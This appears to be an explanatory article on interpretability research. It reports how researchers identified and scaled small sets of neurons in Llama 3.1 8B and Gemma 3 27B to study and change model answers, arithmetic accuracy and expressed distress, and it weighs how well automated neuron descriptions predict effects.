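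About 200 of the model's 458,752 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests, as few as the researchers needed with autoencoder features. With the same method of estimating contributions, they needed about 100 times as many entries of the feed-forward layers' outputs as neurons. This is good evidence for the argument that neurons form a privileged basis.

The agreement result shows which neurons the model uses, not what they detect. A neuron could be among the 200 without responding to any pattern that a person could describe. The result also comes from a narrow task with simple sentence templates, and other tasks could depend on different neurons, or on more of them.

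A second experiment in the same paper selected neurons by both their contribution to an answer and their descriptions. To answer a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model has to connect Dallas to Texas and Texas to Austin. The researchers found 257 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that contributed strongly to the answer. Using the automated descriptions by Choi and colleagues, they picked 23 of these with a clear connection to the question. They sorted the 23 into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital".

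Next, they multiplied the activations in each group by a number between −4 and 4. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's description. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the top answer was still a state capital, but of a different state. The "state" group had no such effect.

One neuron in the "say a capital" group had a large effect by itself. Its description is about the word "is" in statements about state capitals. The researchers scaled its activation between zero and twice the normal value in 50 similar questions, and in most of them they could change the top answer from the capital to the state. By contrast, Huang and colleagues had found no task in GPT-2 XL where swapping a single neuron's activation changed the answer.

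The two results are compatible, because the newer study first selected neurons by their contribution to the answer. It therefore shows that some neurons with sensible descriptions affect the model's answers, but not that a sensible description makes a neuron likely to do so. The researchers also picked the 23 neurons by hand and chose a multiplier for each group, which made it easier to find a fitting effect.

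The paper lists 13 of the 23 neurons for their negative activations, including the one that could change the answer by itself. An annotator who saw only passages with positive activations would have missed the negative activations that mattered here.

Shabalin and Piotrowski report two further interventions. One was in Llama 3.1 8B, where earlier researchers had traced addition to 28 neurons in layer 18 that respond to numbers in regular cycles, for example every ten. Setting these neurons to zero reduced the model's accuracy on additions from 94.3% to 23.6%. The pattern is precise, but a person reading ordinary web passages might never have noticed it.

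The other intervention targeted the distress that Gemma 3 27B expressed after users repeatedly rejected its answers to impossible puzzles. The researchers collected neurons that contributed to this behaviour, and a language model kept 41 whose top texts and promoted words seemed related to emotion. Reversing and enlarging these neurons' output vectors reduced the share of conversations with a high distress rating from 66% to 31% and left scores on two general tests unchanged. Determining whether the descriptions helped would require a comparison with the neurons that the language model rejected.

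The published examples from this set vary in clarity. A neuron in layer 41 is as clear as any from 2021. Its top texts contain "apology", "apologies" or "apologize", and its output vector promotes the same words. A neuron in layer 31 is less clear. It is labelled "emotional markers", but its top texts include a meeting time and the date stamp of a web comment, and the word it promotes most is "Credit".
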